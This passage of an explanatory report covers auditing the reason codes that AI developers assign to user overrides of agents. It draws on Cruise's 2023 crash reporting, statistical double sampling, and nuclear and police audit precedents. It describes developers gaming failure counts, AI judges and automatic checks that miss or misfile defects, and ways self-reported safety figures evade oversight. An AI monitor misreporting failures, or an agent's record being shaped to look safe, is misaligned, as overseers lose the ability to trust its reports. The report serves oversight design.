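The second row roughly describes a company that picks the milder of two defensible codes. An auditor may disagree with the choice but will rarely be able to prove it wrong, let alone dishonest. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This seems fair, since developers shouldn't be punished for every judgement that turns out badly. But it means that a company trying to maximize its profits would seldom need to lie, because it could do better by resolving every ambiguity in its own favor.

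The third row uses SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. One concealed incident might involve several violations, such as failing to report it and then making a false statement about it. Even so, the fines alone are unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain millions from a permit or a product launch.

The model leaves out several factors, including the chance that employees will expose the miscoding. With a penalty of $20 million, a 5% chance of a whistleblower providing proof costs the company $1 million on average, which is enough to cancel the gain even without an audit. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other staff depend on California's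 general whistleblower law for protection.

Concern for reputation can give a company more to gain from a milder code, because a good safety record is valuable, but a company caught concealing a failure may lose far more in sales than it pays in fines. A milder code may also benefit a manager while harming the company, for example if the manager gets a bonus for a low failure count and the company pays any fine.

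The model also assumes that somebody knows the right code and chooses another. A higher penalty won't directly change the decision of someone who picks the wrong code by mistake, though it may persuade the company to train and supervise that person better.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise's reports on its October 2023 crash give some real figures for P and show how hard it can be to tell a deliberate choice from an error.

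The Cruise car stopped after hitting the pedestrian, but it didn't detect that she was underneath and dragged her while trying to pull over. Police considered the driver who hit her first to be most at fault, so "hit by another vehicle" would have accurately described the cause, but it would have left out the dragging, which was the worst thing the Cruise car did.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. The Cruise employees at the meetings planned to play a 45-second video without explaining it. In several meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing all of it clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to the DMV or to NHTSA, the federal regulator.

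Cruise had a day to send NHTSA a written report, which a paralegal drafted. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the report didn't mention the dragging. The paralegal told investigators he hadn't known about it. Cruise changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but no one discussed adding the dragging. Some employees later said they had thought the form covered only the collision. A week after the first report, the paralegal, who could decide alone whether there was anything to add, filed a second one stating that there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a written report to NHTSA on November 3.

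The evidence on intent is mixed. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that employees had tried to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm conducted 88 interviews but none with the regulators, and its clients were the companies under suspicion.

Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Companies sometimes accept charges to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't show what any particular employee was thinking, but it makes an entirely innocent explanation harder to believe.

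| Consequence for Cruise | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fine from the state's utilities regulator | $112,500 | Withholding information |
| NHTSA civil penalty | $1,500,000 | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | The false record |
| Settlement with the pedestrian | $8,000,000 | Her injuries |
| Suspension of driverless permits | No fixed amount | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information |

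The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise the maximum it could, $7,500 for each of 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, according to a commission ruling. The three fines for concealment total about $2.1 million. If a developer gained $1 million by miscoding and an audit had a 50% chance of proving it, auditors would have to examine about 95% of cases for fines totaling $2.1 million to deter miscoding.

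The suspension surely cost Cruise far more, but it's unclear how much of that was a penalty for the incomplete account. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites both misrepresentation and the safety of the vehicles, so the department might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging immediately. The correct value of P is the difference between what Cruise lost and what it would have lost after an honest report, which is between $2.1 million and the full cost of losing the permits.

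Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on October 3, and the DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. No routine audit uncovered the omission. It was much easier to discover because Cruise had given several bodies different amounts of information. An AI developer that keeps the only log of an incident would face less risk that an omission would be discovered this way.

The case also led to a review of Cruise's other reports. The company amended four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, to add details about what its automated system had done. Regulators who find one miscoded event may therefore look for others, which increases the risk for a company that has miscoded many.

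### Pressure in the other direction

Companies have a good reason to code overrides accurately, because their engineers need to find the real fault, but this reason applies mostly to internal records. At Cruise, a director posted in a company-wide channel at 3:45 a.m., about six hours after the crash, that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging until a month later.

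False records also create legal risks, as they did for Cruise. An honest report of a crash might lead to a recall or a lawsuit, but concealing the crash can add a criminal charge. A lawyer would therefore often recommend the harsher code, at least when the facts are clear and other people have copies of the evidence.

Heavier penalties can also do harm, because people supervising a system may hesitate to override it if the company counts every override against it. If a test driver waits half a second before braking, a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers another 7.5 metres. Such hesitation would improve the published rate but make the test more dangerous. Safe Autonomy (2020), a blog about self-driving safety, calls it "much too simplistic" to assume that a car is ready to drive alone once disengagements reach zero.

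Penalties for unreported incidents can also discourage companies from looking for them. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that keeps fewer logs may have fewer deadlines to meet. The law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and follow procedures for identifying incidents, but a developer could still write undemanding ones.

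In January 2020, Cruise co-founder and chief technology officer Kyle Vogt argued more broadly that counting disengagements encouraged companies to make their tests and demonstrations easier. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he said companies would choose routes carefully, avoid areas with many cyclists and pedestrians, and limit the maneuvers their cars attempted. He also said that some takeovers at Cruise were a courtesy to other drivers or an overcautious reaction, like a passenger's urge to grab the wheel.

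Vogt had an interest in this argument because Cruise tested in San Francisco, where driving is difficult. He named no companies in the passage that Jalopnik quotes. But the incentive he described is real, and a company can act on it without miscoding any takeovers. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 1,000 miles in a city and every 5,000 miles in a suburb. If it drives 80,000 miles in the city and 20,000 in the suburb, it will have about 84 takeovers. If the company reverses the two distances, the car will have about 36, and its takeover rate will fall by 57% even though the car is no better.

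An audit of the codes would find nothing wrong with those figures. Readers would need to know where the car had driven, which is presumably one reason NHTSA's order required Cruise to report its miles by zip code. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to publish override rates by type of task, so that a developer couldn't improve its overall rate by giving the agent easier work.

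## How many records must an auditor recode, and what do the results show?

An auditor can check a developer's reason codes without recoding every override. In double sampling, the developer codes all the overrides, and the auditor carefully recodes a random sample and uses the errors found there to estimate the number of errors in the rest. Tenenbein proposed the method in the early 1970s, according to *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013), a paper about errors in the US government's count of farms.

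Suppose a developer logs 10,000 overrides in a year and codes 200 as safety failures and 9,800 as benign. The auditor draws 400 benign records at random, mixes in 50 of the safety failures, and hides the original codes from the people recoding them, much as the C-CASA researchers did.

| Developer's code | Records | Recoded | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 9,800 | 400 | 8 | 196 |
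| Safety failure | 200 | 50 | 5 | 20 |

The 8 hidden failures are 2% of the benign sample, and 2% of 9,800 is 196. Adding these to the 200 reported failures gives 396, nearly double the published count. Subtracting the 20 reported failures that were probably benign leaves an estimated total of 376.

These estimates are rough because 8 is a small number. The 95% interval for hidden failures runs from about 100 to 382. But even at the lower end, the developer would have missed about a third of its failures.

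Most of the sample should come from the benign codes because they cover far more records. A 2% error rate there means 196 missed failures, while a 10% error rate among the safety failures adds only 20 false ones. Each error found in the benign sample also represents about 25 records, compared with 4 in the other sample, so chance affects the benign estimate more. An auditor recoding 450 records would estimate the total most precisely by taking about 430 from the benign codes.

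The auditor should sample each benign code separately. A code that the developer used only 60 times would contribute two or three records to a single random sample of 400, too few to show whether the developer is using that code to hide problematic overrides.

### The cost of showing that hidden failures are rare

Finding no hidden failures in a sample doesn't show that there are none. By an approximation called the rule of three, if none of n sampled records is wrong, the true error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The table applies a slightly more exact version to the 9,800 benign records.

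| Benign records recoded, with no hidden failures found | Hidden failures there could still be |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 290 |
| 400 | About 70 |
| 1,000 | About 27 |
| 2,540 | 9 |

Suppose the developer wants to claim that at most 0.1% of its 9,800 benign codes hide failures. By the rule of three, the auditor must recode about 3,000 records and find no hidden failures, but about 2,500 are enough here because the sample is a large share of the total. If 10 of the 9,800 records were hidden failures, a random sample of a quarter of the records would miss all 10 only about one time in twenty.

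One hidden failure would spoil this result. An auditor who wanted to allow for one would need to plan a sample of about 3,900.

The experts who labeled failures for the Who&When dataset took about 27 minutes per failure. At that speed, recoding 400 records would take 180 hours, and recoding 2,500 would take more than 1,100. Many overrides are surely simpler than those failures, but some have much longer logs.

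The 0.1% standard may also be stricter than most readers need. Ten hidden failures would change a published count of 200 by only 5%. To show there are fewer than 50 hidden failures, the auditor would have to recode about 570 records and find none.

### Why 98% agreement can mean little

A developer might offer simpler evidence, such as a second coder who agreed with 98% of its codes. This sounds excellent, but for rare events it can be close to worthless. Suppose two coders each classify the same 1,000 events:

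| | Second coder: failure | Second coder: benign |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: failure | 10 | 10 |
| First coder: benign | 10 | 970 |

The two coders agree on 980 of 1,000 events, or 98%. But of the 30 events that at least one of them called a failure, they agree on only 10. A second coder who called every event benign without reading any of them would also agree with the first coder 98% of the time.

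Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder calls 2% of events failures. If they did so at random, both would choose "failure" for 0.04% of events and "benign" for 96.04%, so they would agree on 96.08%. They actually agree on 98%, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. Kappa is zero for the coder who calls everything benign.

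In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently looked for defects in 80 test conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but kappa was only 0.61. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. In 7 of their 8 disagreements, one had caught a genuine defect that the other had missed. A single careful auditor may therefore miss some hidden failures, which would make the estimate of 196 too low.

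Kappa's weakness is that it depends on how common failures are. Suppose two coders each catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 1% of benign events, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their kappa is about 0.80 if half of all events are failures but about 0.42 if 1% are, although the coders are just as good. Publishing the full two-by-two table is better, because readers can calculate whatever measure they like from it.

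### Correcting a count without recoding it

Double sampling also measures the accuracy of the developer's coder. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the coder calls failures, and specificity is the share of benign events that the coder calls benign. In the example, the coder correctly identified 180 of about 376 failures (a sensitivity of 47.9%) and 9,604 of about 9,624 benign events (a specificity of 99.8%).

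If an auditor knows both rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the method for studies in which one AI model grades another's answers. The method remains valid when failures become more or less common, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

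Suppose the developer reports 110 failures among 10,000 overrides the following year, or 1.1%. Correcting this figure with last year's rates gives about 1.9%, or 187 failures, so the agent seems to have become twice as safe.

The coder may instead have become milder. If sensitivity fell to 24%, the developer would catch only 90 of an unchanged 376 failures and, with the same 20 false alarms, would again report 110. The correction gives 187 in both cases, so the auditor would need a fresh sample to distinguish them. A developer that expected the auditor to reuse old rates could even gain by coding more mildly.

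The correction can also make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had an AI model grade the answers of two others, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. The grader was much less reliable on Gemma's answers. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead. Using separate error rates avoided that false conclusion, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. An auditor who measured a classifier's error rates on one version of an agent could make a similar mistake by using them to correct results for the next version.

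When failures are rare, the corrected count also depends heavily on a few false alarms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier had a sensitivity of 87.1% and made 3 mistakes in 94 negative cases, for a specificity of 96.8%. If a classifier with those rates flagged 500 of 10,000 overrides as failures, the corrected estimate would be about 215. With 2 mistakes instead of 3, it would be about 338.

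With even fewer labels, the correction can give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three negative labels for one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. The correction also fails when a check flags nothing, because a reported rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is. The ordering agent's automatic pass/fail check flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them.

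### Can an AI classifier be the second coder?

An AI classifier could recode all 9,800 benign records cheaply, and recent models can classify text about as consistently as people do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave 13 models and three human coders the same codebooks to classify texts from 14 political science studies. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other. People and models also tended to disagree about the same texts, and clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement.

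Lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean the AI is worse. In Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues' *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), models and people applied 72 codes to teachers' messages. The models agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. But an expert who compared pairs of codings without knowing their source preferred the human version 51.5% of the time and the AI version 48.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

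These are good reasons to use AI to check human codes, but weaker reasons to use one AI to check another, because a second coder is useful only if it catches the first one's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

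Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. To measure how much independent information they provided, Kohli used this formula, where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 provide the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would provide only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, so some of these answers may have been defensible, but shared mistakes are still the most likely explanation for many of them.

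*SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels, found a similar result. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so an auditor should at least choose a model from a different family than the developer's.

Errors that the auditor's classifier shares with the developer distort the results most among records coded benign. If the classifier catches 70% of all 376 failures, it misses about 113. In the worst case, all 113 are among the 196 that the developer also missed, so the classifier finds only 83 of the 196, or 42%. In the sample of 400, it would find 3 or 4 hidden failures instead of 8, and the developer would appear to have missed about half as many failures as it did. The auditor should therefore measure the classifier's accuracy against human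 coders on records that the developer coded benign, since its accuracy on all failures could be misleading.

The codebook can also cause two classifiers to make the same mistake. The ordering agent's AI judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization. In 114 conversations, the judge wrote a note describing a problem with the customer's order or its confirmation, and in 113 of them it recorded the problem under "brand voice". A second model with the same three options would probably have done much the same, because it too would have lacked a code for these problems.

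AI classifiers may be most useful for choosing extra records for people to read. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so when the majority was wrong, another model usually had the correct answer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending human reviewers the texts on which models disagree. An auditor who does this still needs people to recode a random sample of the rest.

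### Telling bias from noise

In the table of 1,000 events, each coder flagged 10 that the other called benign. Suppose instead that the second coder had flagged 20 events that the first called benign, and the reverse had never happened. Agreement would still be 98% and kappa would still be about 0.49, but the first coder would clearly be more lenient than the second. If disagreements were equally likely in either direction, all 20 would go the same way by chance only about twice in a million times.

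The direction of errors affects a published total more than their number does. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, an AI judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. The false positives cancelled out half of the false negatives, so the 24 errors lowered the total by only 8. An auditor should report both the number of errors and the net change in the total, because errors that cancel out still leave individual events with the wrong code.

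The auditor must scale the sample's errors up to the full record before comparing the two kinds. The recoded sample of overrides contained similar numbers of hidden failures (8) and false alarms (5), but these represent about 196 and 20 events in the full record. The developer's errors therefore strongly favored the developer.

Random coding errors would usually make the published failure count too high. If a coder gave the wrong code to 2% of events of each kind, about 8 of the 376 real failures would be coded as benign, and about 192 of the 9,624 benign events would be coded as failures. Random errors are therefore a poor explanation when failures are rare and a developer's count is far too low.

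Bias in this sense can be unintentional. Real failures may be harder to recognize than harmless events, or the logging software may suggest a benign code by default. In the farm survey, officials misclassified farms as non-farms at a higher rate than the reverse, which seems unlikely to have been deliberate. The auditor can learn more about the cause by comparing events that mattered to the developer with similar ones that didn't. If 4% of benign codes were assigned to real failures in the month before a permit decision, compared with 1% in other months, incentives become a more likely explanation.

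### Events that recoding can't find or settle

A sample of logged overrides can't include any that the developer never logged. Police records in England and Wales show how serious this gap can be. HMIC, the police inspectorate, reviewed all 43 forces in *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014) and found that 96% of the crime records it checked were classified correctly. An audit of those records alone would have missed the larger problem, which was that police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. For violent crimes, the figure was 33%.

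The police also had a benign code, "no-crime", for cancelling a recorded crime when new evidence showed that none had happened. Inspectors reviewed 3,246 of these decisions and found that 664 (20%) were wrong, including more than 200 involving rape. They found little hard evidence of deliberate manipulation and mainly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules.

To find unrecorded crimes, inspectors sample the incidents that police logged and check whether each one should have been recorded as a crime, according to the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to sample whole sessions, including those with no logged override. Since the inspections began, the share of reported crimes that police record has risen from 80.5% in 2014 to 94.8%, according to The Independent's *Police slammed as more than 285,000 crimes were not recorded last year*.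 But sampling can't find events that are missing from the logs, such as a crime that nobody reported or a deleted folder that the user restored outside the session.

Double sampling also assumes that the auditor's code is correct. For cases where no perfect coder exists, *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) proposes classifying cases more than once with the same imperfect method and estimating its accuracy from the results. This can reveal careless slips, but not a misreading of the codebook that a coder repeats every time. Several coders can also share a misreading. Liu and colleagues found that, for some codes, the expert rejected an interpretation the human coders had agreed on. However, they had only one expert, and another might have sided with the coders.

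When experts disagree after reading the same evidence, the auditor can publish a range instead of forcing a decision. Suppose three experts recode the 400 benign records:

| Rule for counting a hidden failure | Found in the sample | Estimate for all 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| All three experts call it a failure | 5 | 122 |
| At least two do | 8 | 196 |
| At least one does | 14 | 343 |

Recoding more records would reduce the sampling error around each of the three estimates, but not the differences between them. Reducing those would take a clearer codebook, and even a clear one won't determine the right code for some events. A range also suits records with too little evidence to judge, such as the four pilot deviations that the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General couldn't resolve because the radar data was gone.

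## What would an independent audit of AI agents' override codes need?

An auditor who knows how many records to recode still has to obtain them and have some reason to trust them. A useful audit would need:

1. a complete record of events that the developer can't edit
2. records that last long enough for someone to recode them
3. a published codebook, with a date on every change
4. counts under both the old and the new rules after a change
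5. raw totals next to the filtered ones
6. coders who don't report to the people they judge
7. a penalty for false entries

Each of these has a precedent in another field. None of the AI laws and commitments described below requires all seven, and none specifically covers reason codes.

### A record that starts before anyone judges the cause

If a developer decides afterwards which overrides to log, it can leave out the worst ones. The software should therefore log every override when it happens, before anyone has judged why the person intervened.

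Some cars already do this. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can stay in a motorway lane on their own and prompt the driver to take over when necessary. Each must carry a recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which logs the events below. The right-hand column lists possible equivalents for an AI agent.

| What the car records | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| The system switches on | A session starts |
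| The driver switches it off, and how: a dedicated control, the steering, the accelerator or the brake | The user presses stop, refuses an action or takes over the task |
| The car asks the driver to take over, and why: a planned or unplanned event, an unavailable, absent or unbelted driver, a system failure, or the driver's use of a pedal | The agent stops to ask for help |
| The car reduces or suppresses the driver's input | The software delays or ignores a user's command |
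| An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends | A safeguard blocks an action |
| The car begins a manoeuvre to minimise risk, such as stopping because the driver hasn't responded | The agent stops work because nobody has answered it |
| A collision | Confirmed harm, such as lost files |
| A severe failure of the system or the vehicle | The agent or one of its tools crashes |

Each entry includes the date and time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. According to GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, the recorder's main purpose is to help monitor safety and to show when the system was in control, not to settle who is liable.

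Most of these entries are things a machine can detect, so the count of takeovers is fairly trustworthy. But the recorder stores that the driver braked, not whether she feared a crash or wanted to stop for coffee, so an auditor would need more evidence to code the reasons.

UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*, written for automated driving more generally, recommends also storing detailed data on the car's movements and sensors during triggering events such as collisions. A takeover that prevents a collision might not trigger this fuller recording, although it is the kind of event an override auditor most needs to see. An agent's log should therefore keep the full context of every override. For the "backup_old" folder, that means the delete command, the steps that led to it, the moment the user pressed stop and the message the user typed.

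Regulation 157 also requires protection against tampering, such as data erasure. For an AI agent, one method is to give each record a fingerprint, a short code computed from the record's contents and the previous fingerprint. The developer sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor every day. If someone later edits record 4,000 of 10,000, the fingerprints from that record onward will no longer match the ones the auditor holds. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to detect wrongly issued security certificates.

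Fingerprints can't show that an entry was true when the software recorded it, or that the software logged everything. To look for missing sessions, the auditor could compare the log with an independent count, such as one from billing records.

The EU AI Act requires less than this. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to automatically log events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use, and Article 14 requires that people be able to override or stop these systems. But Article 12 doesn't list overrides or the reasons for them among the events to log. It is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must identify the people who checked each result, and lawmakers could have been equally specific about overrides. Many coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway, and the rules for that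 category don't start to apply until December 2027.

Technical standards help with the format of the records. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging, sets out a common way to describe events. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software activity records, lets a company send its records to a system it chooses. Anthropic supports OpenTelemetry in Claude Code, so a business customer can keep its own copy of the event records. The developer can't alter that copy, but it has no field for why a user refused an action.

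### How long to keep the records

*OIG Investigation* (Scovel, 2008), the inspector general's report on the Dallas radar facility, describes an event from July 4, 2006 that a manager had closed as a non-event. A controller later alleged that it was an operational deviation. Experts could not check the allegation because the FAA had destroyed the radar data after 45 days, as its policy allowed.

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems and organizations that use them to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. This is much longer than 45 days, but it may still be too short for an annual audit. Suppose a developer publishes its figures for the previous year in January and the auditor starts on March 1. If the developer keeps records for only six months, those from January to August of that year are gone, and the auditor can check only the last third of the year.

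Keeping everything for 18 months would solve this but would somewhat reduce users' privacy. It might be better for the auditor to draw a random sample every month, after the developer has assigned its codes, and have only those records kept longer.

### Publishing the rules and the totals

A codebook needs a way to settle new questions, because no list of codes anticipates every case. In US nuclear power, for example, plant operators report performance indicators under an industry guideline that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts. If an inspector and an operator interpret the guideline differently, the operator can submit a "frequently asked question" for discussion at a public meeting, according to NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification* (2024). The answers are numbered, and some update the guideline.

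An AI developer could do the same with the folder case by publishing whether it matters that a user who stopped an agent from deleting something irreplaceable never mentioned the folder. Publishing either answer would stop the developer from deciding one way in March and another in June.

When the coding rules change, the developer should code some of the same events under both versions. When the United States adopted a new classification of causes of death in 1999, the National Center for Health Statistics coded 1996 deaths under both the old and new rules. It found about 30% fewer deaths attributed to influenza and pneumonia under the new rules. Without that comparison, people might have thought that doctors had become much better at treating pneumonia. Double coding would take less work for overrides, since an AI classifier can apply two codebooks to the same records in a few hours.

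Readers also need to see how many events each exclusion removes. The developer with 10,000 overrides and 200 reported safety failures might publish this:

| | Overrides |
|---|---|
| All overrides logged | 10,000 |
| Planned tests | −1,200 |
| User changed requirements | −3,100 |
| Missing context | −4,000 |
| Slow or excessive work | −1,500 |
| Safety failures | 200 |

The numbers are invented, but an auditor could use a table like this to decide where to look first. If "missing context" rose from 4,000 to 4,150 the next year while safety failures fell from 200 to 50, the auditor would have good reason to recode more of the "missing context" records. Aviation's engine shutdown rate shows that a regulator can require a raw total.

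### How nuclear inspectors checked operators' own figures

The nuclear indicators are also a good model for the check itself. One of them is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Operators report the figures voluntarily, but federal rules require them to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Under the procedure NRC describes, inspectors checked the indicators every year in several ways.

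Inspectors compared each figure with records the operator kept for other purposes, for example by counting the shutdowns in its event reports. They also looked for events the operator should have counted but hadn't. The plant recorded workers' doses when they left an area with radiation controls, and inspectors reviewed at least ten of the doses above 100 millirem to see whether any exceeded the work permit's limit.

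An operator could report that a safety system had failed but leave the failure out of the indicator because of an engineering analysis. The inspector then had to check whether the exclusion applied and whether the assumptions in the analysis were valid. Nobody outside Google could make this check when the company left out takeovers on the basis of its own simulations.

All this took an estimated 19 to 23 hours a year at a site with one reactor. The first check of a new site or indicator was supposed to cover all the data, and later checks only a sample.

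The NRC has since made these checks optional, in a notice dated September 1 (NRC, 2026). King (2026) gives the reasons in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. Inspectors had found very few violations, few of those had changed how the NRC treated a plant, and inspectors felt the checks took too much time for their safety benefit. King recommended moving the important parts of the check into other inspections.

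This is some evidence that routine checks of self-reported figures can take more effort than they are worth. But operators may have reported accurately because they knew someone would check. The case for dropping the checks is also weaker for AI agents. King describes shutdown data as objective and generally not open to interpretation, but an override code like "missing context" is open to interpretation. The NRC also plans to keep at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, so it will still have people on site who can notice a wrong figure. It would make sense to audit override codes thoroughly at first, and less often if the error rate is low.

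An auditor must be independent of the people whose figures they check, which the quality assurance manager in Dallas was not. Nuclear inspectors, for example, work for the NRC rather than the plant. Inside an AI company, it would help if the people who assign the codes reported to the board instead of the team that builds the agent, but they would still work for a company that benefits from a low failure count.

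### Consequences that don't require proof of lying

Fines for false entries have limited force because it is so hard to prove that someone chose the wrong code on purpose. The NRC can also publicly flag a performance indicator when the operator doesn't resolve a major or repeated error in its data. Under the NRC's *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* (2026), an error is "major" if correcting it would push the indicator past a threshold that may change how the NRC responds. The NRC turns the flagged indicator grey on its public website, marks it with a "D" for discrepant, and can then collect the data itself. The mark stays until the NRC is satisfied that the operator can report correctly.

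The NRC doesn't have to establish a motive to do this, though an inaccurate report can also violate federal rules. An auditor of AI agents could similarly mark a developer's failure rate as unreliable when recoding suggests the true rate is twice as high. The developer would then lose most of the benefit of the low figure, whether it was dishonest or only careless.

### What the public can check

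US crash reports show how confidentiality can prevent outsiders from checking a cause. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes the reports. Companies can claim business confidentiality for some fields, including the software version, the written narrative, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA then removes the text of those fields from the public version.

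In 2025, Tesla made this claim for the narratives of its robotaxi crashes, while Waymo's narratives were public. Readers could still see when and where a Tesla had crashed and how badly anyone was hurt. But the narrative is often the only field that describes who did what. A reader would interpret a crash very differently if, for instance, the narrative showed that a remote employee had been steering.

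Some narratives may contain trade secrets, though Waymo's practice suggests that companies can often describe a crash without revealing any. A reasonable compromise for override codes would be to let the auditor read everything and require the developer to publish a short summary of each serious event. The developer should also publish how many narratives it withheld under each code, because the auditor should look more closely at codes whose records are mostly secret.

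### What AI auditors can see today

Outside evaluators of AI have mostly tested models and rarely examined records of how customers use them. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, for example, it let METR read the model's reasoning during METR's own tests and answered some questions about training. Such access can reveal what a model might do, but not whether the company coded past overrides correctly. METR's investigation of Anthropic's 2026 incidents may go further, but those incidents happened in tests, not in customers' sessions.

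For data on ordinary use, outsiders have Anthropic's table of common reasons for interruptions, which they can't trace back to individual events, and datasets from volunteers, such as *SWE-chat*.

Six companies have now agreed to hire outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they accepted dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

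| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet to check that the company is complying |

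The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. None of the five mentions overrides or reason codes. A company could add a codebook and a logging rule to its internal standards in January, and its auditor could then check them. But the company could also satisfy the commitment with an audit that covers no overrides.

Other recent proposals leave a similar gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outsiders use non-public information to verify AI companies' safety claims, with four levels of assurance. A published override rate could be one of those claims, but the proposal covers safety and security practices in general. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC that combines a conventional audit of controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. The tests are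 useful, but they don't show how the developer classified the occasions when users stopped an agent.

### Would an audit invade users' privacy?

Users' privacy is probably the most serious objection to an independent audit. Anthropic says privacy constraints mean it "cannot manually inspect the underlying data" behind its study of interruptions. If its staff can't read the sessions, it could hardly give them to an outside auditor. Many users have good reason to want this protection, since a coding session may contain passwords, customer records or details of unreleased products.

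An auditor doesn't need everyone's sessions, though. The developer could ask users for permission to include their overrides in an audit. Anthropic's sample had 500,000 interruptions, so if users agreed to a review of even 0.1% of them, the auditor would have 500 to read. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, for example by working on less sensitive projects, where an unsafe action does less damage. The auditor could partly correct for this by comparing the two groups on facts that software can record without anyone reading the session, such as its length and the type of action the user stopped.

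Removing names and other private details also helps, as it did when suicide experts recoded the drug trials, but it can remove evidence the coder needs. If the software replaces "customer records" with "data" in the folder case, the coder can't tell how serious the deletion would have been. It might be better to let a few people read the full record on a secure computer and take away only their codes.

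### Cost, and who pays the auditor

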